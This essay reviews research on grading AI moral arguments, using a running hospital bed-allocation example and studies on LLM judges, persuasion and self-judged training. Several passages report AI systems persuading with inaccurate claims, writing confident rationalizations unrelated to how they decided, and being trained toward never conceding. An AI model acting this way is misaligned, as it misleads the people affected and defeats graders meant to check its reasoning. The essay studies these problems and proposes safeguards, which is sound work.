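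Two judges mark the answers by three criteria from the philosopher Trudy Govier. The claims must be acceptable (reasonable to believe), relevant to the conclusion, and together sufficient to support it. An answer can fail a criterion, meet it partly or meet it fully. The judges also mark the defence as a whole and record separately whether the model kept to its position.

In the intensive-care case, the system might write, "Ana should get the bed because it will give her more years of life than it would give Ben." This is an argument from consequences, so one critical question is how likely the consequences are. The system answers that the bed raises Ana's chance of survival by 30 percentage points and that she would live another 45 years if she survives, so the bed would give her 13.5 expected years, compared with 6 for Ben. Those claims match the file and answer the question, so they meet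 all three criteria.

A second critical question is whether any bad consequences count against the choice. The judge therefore asks what Ben would lose, and the marks depend on the reply.

| Reply | Acceptable | Relevant | Sufficient grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ben has little to gain from the bed." | No, his chance would rise by 40 points | Yes | No |
| "Ana's doctors have worked hard to save her." | Yes, if true | No | No |
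| "Ben loses a larger gain in survival, but Ana gains more years." | Yes | Yes | Partly, as it doesn't explain why years come first |
| "Ben loses a larger gain in survival. We put years first because local people of all ages, asked in advance, chose that rule." | Yes, if true | Yes | Open to dispute |

A doctor who would have chosen Ben could agree with nearly everything in the table, but might dispute the last entry, on whether the grounds are sufficient. Someone who thinks a hospital should never count years won't accept a public vote as sufficient grounds for doing so, while someone who thinks the public should decide may accept it. Judging sufficiency can therefore mean taking a side in the original dispute. The judges in the study disagreed most about grounds and sufficiency. They hardly ever disagreed about relevance, but so few answers were irrelevant that they had little to disagree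 about.

### What the cross-questioning found

Henselmans and colleagues tested nine models on 200 dilemmas in which neither option was clearly better. Their average scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.89 on a 0-to-1 scale. The models' most common weakness was failing to give sufficient grounds, and they rarely contradicted themselves outright.

The two judges agreed 89.6% of the time on whether a defence had failed at least one criterion, and human reviewers settled the other cases. Agreement was high partly because only about 18% of defences failed. Two judges who each failed that proportion at random would agree about 70% of the time. The actual judges disagreed most often about defences from Claude Sonnet 4.6 (29% of them) and Llama 3.3 (30%), which together produced two-thirds of all the failures.

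Henselmans and colleagues regard the generally good scores as evidence against a strong form of the facsimile problem, in which a model that only imitates moral reasoning would fail under questioning. But they also report that the same models failed coherence tests in a companion study, *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, in which the models made moral decisions as agents. A hospital's system could likewise defend choosing Ana on Monday, then defend choosing Ben on Tuesday, and score well both times.

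All eight models that Henselmans and colleagues could compare defended their earlier reasoning better than their justifications, but the average advantage was less than 0.04 on every criterion. The researchers had to leave out GPT-5.4 because its reasoning is encrypted, and they had only a summary of the reasoning for two other models. Models could see their justifications while defending their reasoning, but couldn't see their reasoning while defending their justifications. The researchers acknowledge that this extra information may have helped.

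They say the result is the opposite of what one would expect if models polish their justifications after deciding. It does count against the idea that polished justifications are easier to defend. But it isn't evidence about how the model decided, because whether an argument survives questioning doesn't depend on when the model reached its verdict.

The judge found the same type of argument in the reasoning and the justification for only 58% to 80% of dilemmas, depending on the model. Most texts used value-based practical reasoning, which recommends an action because it serves a goal that some value supports. Arguments from consequences rose from about 8% of the reasoning to 16% of the justifications. Samway and colleagues found a similar shift when models explained their choices after deciding. If the hospital published only the justifications, readers might think that its system gave outcomes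 more weight than its reasoning suggested.

Some of the apparent switching may come from the judge. A single model classified every text, and many arguments fit more than one scheme. For example, "Life is precious, and Ana stands to gain more of it" appeals to both a value and a consequence. Having the judge classify the same texts twice would show how often its classifications changed. The lowest figure, 58%, is for Llama 3.3, which often didn't follow the instruction to mark where its answer began, so the researchers couldn't always separate its justification from its reasoning.

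### What a good defence leaves open

Both judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were also among the nine models tested. GPT-5.4 had the best average score, and Claude had the highest rate of failure. Favouritism is unlikely to explain these results, since the judges almost never disagreed about GPT-5.4's defences, and GPT-5.4 failed Claude's defences for insufficient overall support about as often as Claude itself did. But judges with similar totals can still disagree about individual answers, as the 29% figure for Claude's defences shows. Henselmans and colleagues suggest adding two judges from other companies, which would make the ranking of models more reliable.

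The marking also discourages models from qualifying their claims. Defences that scored poorly on grounds typically contained about ten words such as "might" and "perhaps", compared with six or seven in the others, although the two groups were similar in length. Some of this hedging may have been evasive. But if Ben's family point out that Ana's 80% comes from an old test, admitting that the case for choosing her is now weaker is a better answer than confidently repeating the figure. That admission could still lose marks because it leaves the original conclusion with less support. Training a system to maximise this score might therefore teach it never to concede anything.

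Henselmans and colleagues don't count a change of position as a failure in itself. They found no way to tell a justified concession from an evasive one by its wording. They suggest that future tests let the people affected by a decision accept or reject what the model says. Ben's family could say whether a concession answered their objection, but their approval wouldn't prove that it was sound, since a system could win them over by agreeing with whatever they said.

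None of these grading methods can show that a system based its decision on the argument it gave. A system that decided by age alone could still write an analysis of survival, years of life and fairness that earned full marks on a rubric, and then answer every critical question about it.

The hospital can learn more by asking questions whose answers it can test. If the system says it chose Ana because she would gain more expected years, the judge could ask how few remaining years Ana would need to have for it to choose Ben instead. With a 30-point gain in her chance of survival, Ana needs more than 20 remaining years to beat Ben's 6 expected years, so a consistent answer is "fewer than 20". The hospital can then change Ana's remaining years to 19 in her file, keep her age and everything else the same, and run the system again. If it still chooses Ana, the hospital can't rely on that answer,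 however well the system defended it.

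## Whether graders reward sound argument or persuasive prose

Rubrics and cross-questioning only work if the grader can tell a sound argument from a merely well-written one. Suppose the hospital's system writes two defences of choosing Ana. One is a fluent paragraph about hope and dignity that leaves out Ben's larger gain. The other is a clumsy note that mentions his gain and explains why years of life came first. A good grader should prefer the note. Researchers have evidence that length, tone and order of presentation can influence human and machine graders, but they know less about how often these outweigh substance.

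### Ratings by people who don't know the author

In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) asked 286 US adults to compare ten pairs of short passages about whether an act was wrong. Some acts were moral offences, such as holding a passer-by at gunpoint, and others only broke a convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. In each pair, a philosophy student had written one passage and GPT-4 the other. The researchers chose the best answers from 68 students but always used GPT-4's first answer. They didn't mention computers at this stage, and only seven participants guessed that a machine had written some of the passages.

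Participants compared ten pairs of passages, each with one by GPT-4 and one by a student, and picked the better passage, or neither, on ten measures. On intelligence, they preferred GPT-4's passage in an average of 3.0 more pairs than the student's. GPT-4's lead was 2.4 pairs for rationality, 2.1 for agreement, 1.5 for trustworthiness and 1.2 for virtue. Compassion, emotion and bias showed no clear difference. If nobody had answered "no preference", a lead of 3.0 would mean that GPT-4 won 6.5 pairs and the students 3.5, so the students' answers still won fairly often.

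The ratings are weak evidence of who makes better moral decisions. In the robbery example, both passages call the act wrong. GPT-4's cites the victim's "right to safety and personal autonomy", while the student's says that the robber hurt an innocent man to feed his addictions. Both give a good reason, and they differ mostly in vocabulary. GPT-4's passages were also about 25% longer on average, although the researchers had asked it to be brief. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes the result to style. Aharoni and colleagues had already recommended repeating the test with passages of matching length, but they pointed out that style and content are hard to separate because readers infer a writer's meaning from word choice.

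Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o against a stronger opponent, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' dilemmas in the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people judged advice on 50 dilemmas and rated GPT-4o's more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, but not significantly more nuanced. Terwiesch and Meincke's earlier *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice* (2023) found no significant difference in how useful people considered Appiah's advice and GPT-4's. The raters included a panel of academics and clergy, MBA students, and people recruited online.

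These models are now old, so the results are better evidence about readers than about current systems. They suggest that many people would welcome a machine's moral explanations, at least if they didn't know the source, but they don't establish that the advice was right. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that such comparisons should be treated with caution because the column's dilemmas are so difficult.

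Models can also write attractive explanations for unreliable choices. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) tested a range of models on realistic dilemmas. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that the models preferred inaction even more strongly than people do, and had a yes–no bias that people don't show. A hospital system biased towards "no" might answer no when asked whether Ana should get the bed, and no again when asked whether Ben should. Each answer could come with an excellent explanation, so a grader who read only one wouldn't notice the bias.

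### Persuasion and accuracy

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured whether arguments changed people's minds. In one experiment, participants rated a policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues and averaged eight hours of paid preparation. The debaters increased agreement by 8.3 points compared with a conversation on a neutral topic, and the AI systems increased it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

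The AI's advantage seems to come from quantity. It averaged 294 words per message, against 54 for the debaters, and replied almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had since been coached. The limit also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12, and people rated its arguments about 12 points weaker on a 100-point scale.

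Offering more evidence is often a legitimate way to persuade someone, but participants seemed largely unable to tell whether the evidence was true. Inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. These correlations can't show that adding a false claim would persuade anyone, but they are a good reason not to rely on ordinary readers to catch one. Suppose the system told Ben's family that he had a 45% chance of survival without the bed, when the figure in his file was 20%. The case for Ana would look much stronger to anyone who hadn't seen the file.

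### Training a model to argue well

In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) of Google DeepMind tested whether training a small Gemma 4 model to argue better would also make it judge better.

They took their dilemmas from *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*. A larger Gemma model found 185 conflicts and expressed each in logical form, as a situation P and two duties, D₁ and D₂. A logic program then checked three conditions:

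- P and D₁ can both hold.
- P and D₂ can both hold.
- P, D₁ and D₂ can't all hold.

In the hospital case, P would be the statement that there is one free bed, and the duties would be to give it to Ana and to give it to Ben. With two free beds, the case would fail the third condition. The check left 156 dilemmas, and the small model argued each from the standpoint of five ethical theories, including utilitarianism and Kant's.

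For each dilemma and theory, the model wrote eight answers and then judged them itself, two at a time. It considered 15 aspects of argument quality, such as whether the premises were acceptable and whether the answer dealt with likely objections, before stating an overall preference. It compared every pair in both orders. If its preference changed with the order, the researchers recorded a tie. They used the results to estimate a strength *s* for each answer, assuming that answer *i* beats answer *j* with probability

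P(i beats j) = e^(sᵢ) ÷ (e^(sᵢ) + ν e^(sⱼ)).

Here ν is a number greater than 1 that allows for ties. If ν were 1.5, two equally strong answers would each win 40% of the time and tie the other 20%. An answer's reward was its strength, minus a penalty if it was longer than its group's average or plus a bonus if it was shorter. Training then made answers with above-average rewards more likely. The researchers applied this training only to the visible answers, not to the reasoning traces before them.

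The method depends on the model being a reasonable judge, so De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues tested it on 15,000 pairs of arguments that people had already rated. Before training, the model gave a clear preference for about two-thirds of the pairs, regardless of which argument came first, and it agreed with the human ratings on 78.5% of those. Across all pairs, it agreed with people on about 52%, disagreed on 14% and left the rest undecided. It agreed much more often when people strongly preferred one argument (93%) than when they were nearly indifferent (55%). The larger Gemma model agreed with people about as often when it reached a decision, but left only 10.7% of pairs undecided.

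This agreement is reassuring only to the extent that the human ratings are reliable. If people gave higher ratings to arguments that sounded confident, a judge could match their ratings by doing the same.

### Firmer verdicts

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues then tested the model on material it had not trained on.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed its verdict on an ambiguous dilemma when the options swapped places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
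| Gave indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sided with the narrator, whichever side told the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepted the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Chose the right moral for a fable from five options | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more decisive and less sensitive to the order of the options, but its judgment didn't improve on any of the last three measures. How often it sided with the narrator barely changed. Its accuracy on fables fell slightly, but the fall is unlikely to be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval for the loss runs from 1.5 to 4.8 points.

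The figures for framing are less certain because the model graded its own replies. The larger Gemma model also found an increase, of 4.3 points, when it graded them. But it flagged 54.3% of the replies from before training, while the small model flagged 5.2%. Training probably made the model more willing to accept a user's framing, but neither model's grades are a reliable estimate of how often it does so.

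De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that this may happen because a model rewarded for reaching verdicts needs a premise, and the easiest one to find is in the user's question. If a manager asked, "Since older patients benefit less from intensive care, who should get the bed?", such a model might choose Ana even though Ben would benefit more. The researchers haven't tested whether framing acceptance rises along with decisiveness during training. However, they got a similar result without training when they showed the original model four carefully chosen examples of good answers. Its reversals fell to 2.1%, while its acceptance of the user's framing rose to 29.0%. It also sided with the narrator less often (26.8%), so decisiveness doesn't make every kind of deference worse.

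### "Must" and "should"

The model used "must" and "should" 24% to 49% more on its second pass through the training dilemmas than on its first, depending on the ethical theory, and it used "because", "though" and "even if" less. In the hospital case, an early answer might have said, "Ana should get the bed because she stands to gain more years, though the bed would improve Ben's chances more." A later one might say, "The hospital must protect the years a patient has left. Thus Ana must have the bed." The later answer sounds firmer but no longer mentions that the bed would help Ben's chances more, which is the fact his family would most want it to address.

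Of the stylistic features the researchers measured, the reward most strongly favoured words like "must" and "should". Much of the increase in these words came from answers getting longer, but some remained after the researchers adjusted for length. The answers grew from about 780 words to 1,078 despite a length penalty. The penalty compared each answer only with others written for the same prompt, so it had no effect when all eight answers to a prompt grew together.

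The judge may not have rewarded rhetoric deliberately. It also gave separate preferences for logic, rhetoric and how well an argument helped to resolve the issue, and its overall preference followed the last of these most closely and rhetoric least. But because all of these preferences came from the same judge, they would look much the same if it had mistaken a firm tone for a good answer to objections.

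"Can", "may" and "might" also became more common under every theory except Kant's, so the model didn't simply become dogmatic. Most of the stylistic changes went in the same direction whichever theory the model was defending, so it didn't adopt one moral theory either. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues warn that such training could produce a model that writes persuasive rationalizations for a verdict someone has already chosen. A hospital could then get an equally confident defence of Ana or Ben on request.

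### How far the result reaches

The experiment used one small model and trained each version of it only once. The novels are all nineteenth-century Western works, but they probably don't explain the result. A version trained on invented dilemmas became about as stable under reordering, and it sided with the narrator more often. So did a version whose training also covered its reasoning traces.

Self-judging may matter more, because a model that grades its own writing may score familiar writing higher. No version was trained against a separate, unchanging judge, so we don't know whether another judge would have rewarded the same style. No person read the trained model's arguments either, so it isn't clear that they got better. Rewarding arguments this judge scored highly didn't improve the model's moral judgment, but we don't know whether rewarding better arguments would.

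The paper's title uses "consistency" narrowly, to mean giving the same verdict when the options change places. Training barely changed another kind of inconsistency, in which a model agrees with whichever side tells the story and so gives incompatible verdicts on the same conflict.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues didn't test whether choices are consistent with stated reasons, which is a separate matter. The hospital's system could choose Ana whichever patient's file came first, give as its reason that she was more likely to survive, and still choose her after her chance of survival fell to 55%. Its choice wouldn't depend on the order of the files, but it would be inconsistent with the reason it gave. To learn whether their training affected this kind of consistency, the researchers would have to run altered cases before and after training. Even if the results were good, a decider could still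 be following a bad principle consistently.

### Safeguards for grading

Hiding the author's identity from graders is an easy precaution. In *A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026), 153 people read answers to dilemmas written by other people or by versions of GPT-3.5, guessed the source of each, and said whether they agreed. They agreed less with answers they believed a machine had written, regardless of who had written them. Some may have guessed "machine" because they disliked the answer, so the bias may be smaller than it looks. Style can also reveal the author when the label is hidden. After Aharoni and colleagues told participants that a computer had written one passage in each pair, 80% of them identified the computer's passage more than half the time.

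Graders should also see each pair of arguments in both orders. The small Gemma judge changed its preference with the order in about 30% of the human-written pairs before training and 38.5% afterwards, even though training had made its own moral verdicts more stable. If the hospital ran each comparison only once, it would record many effects of order as real preferences. It can avoid this by recording a preference that changes with the order as undecided, as the DeepMind researchers did.

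A model shouldn't be the only judge of its own arguments. The disagreement over framing shows how much the choice of judge can matter, and the larger Gemma model was only a partial check, because it came from the same family and nobody had compared its scores on that test with human scores. The hospital would do better to add a model from another company and some human graders, and look at the cases where they disagree. It should also compare arguments of similar length, or at least report how length affects the scores.

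None of these precautions would catch a false figure that every grader believed. Someone should check the facts in an argument against the patients' files before anyone grades the prose. The hospital could also test its graders by giving them two copies of the same argument, one correctly giving Ben a 20% chance of survival without the bed and the other giving him 45%. If graders who have the file in front of them rate both copies equally, the hospital can't use their marks to judge whether an argument's facts are right.
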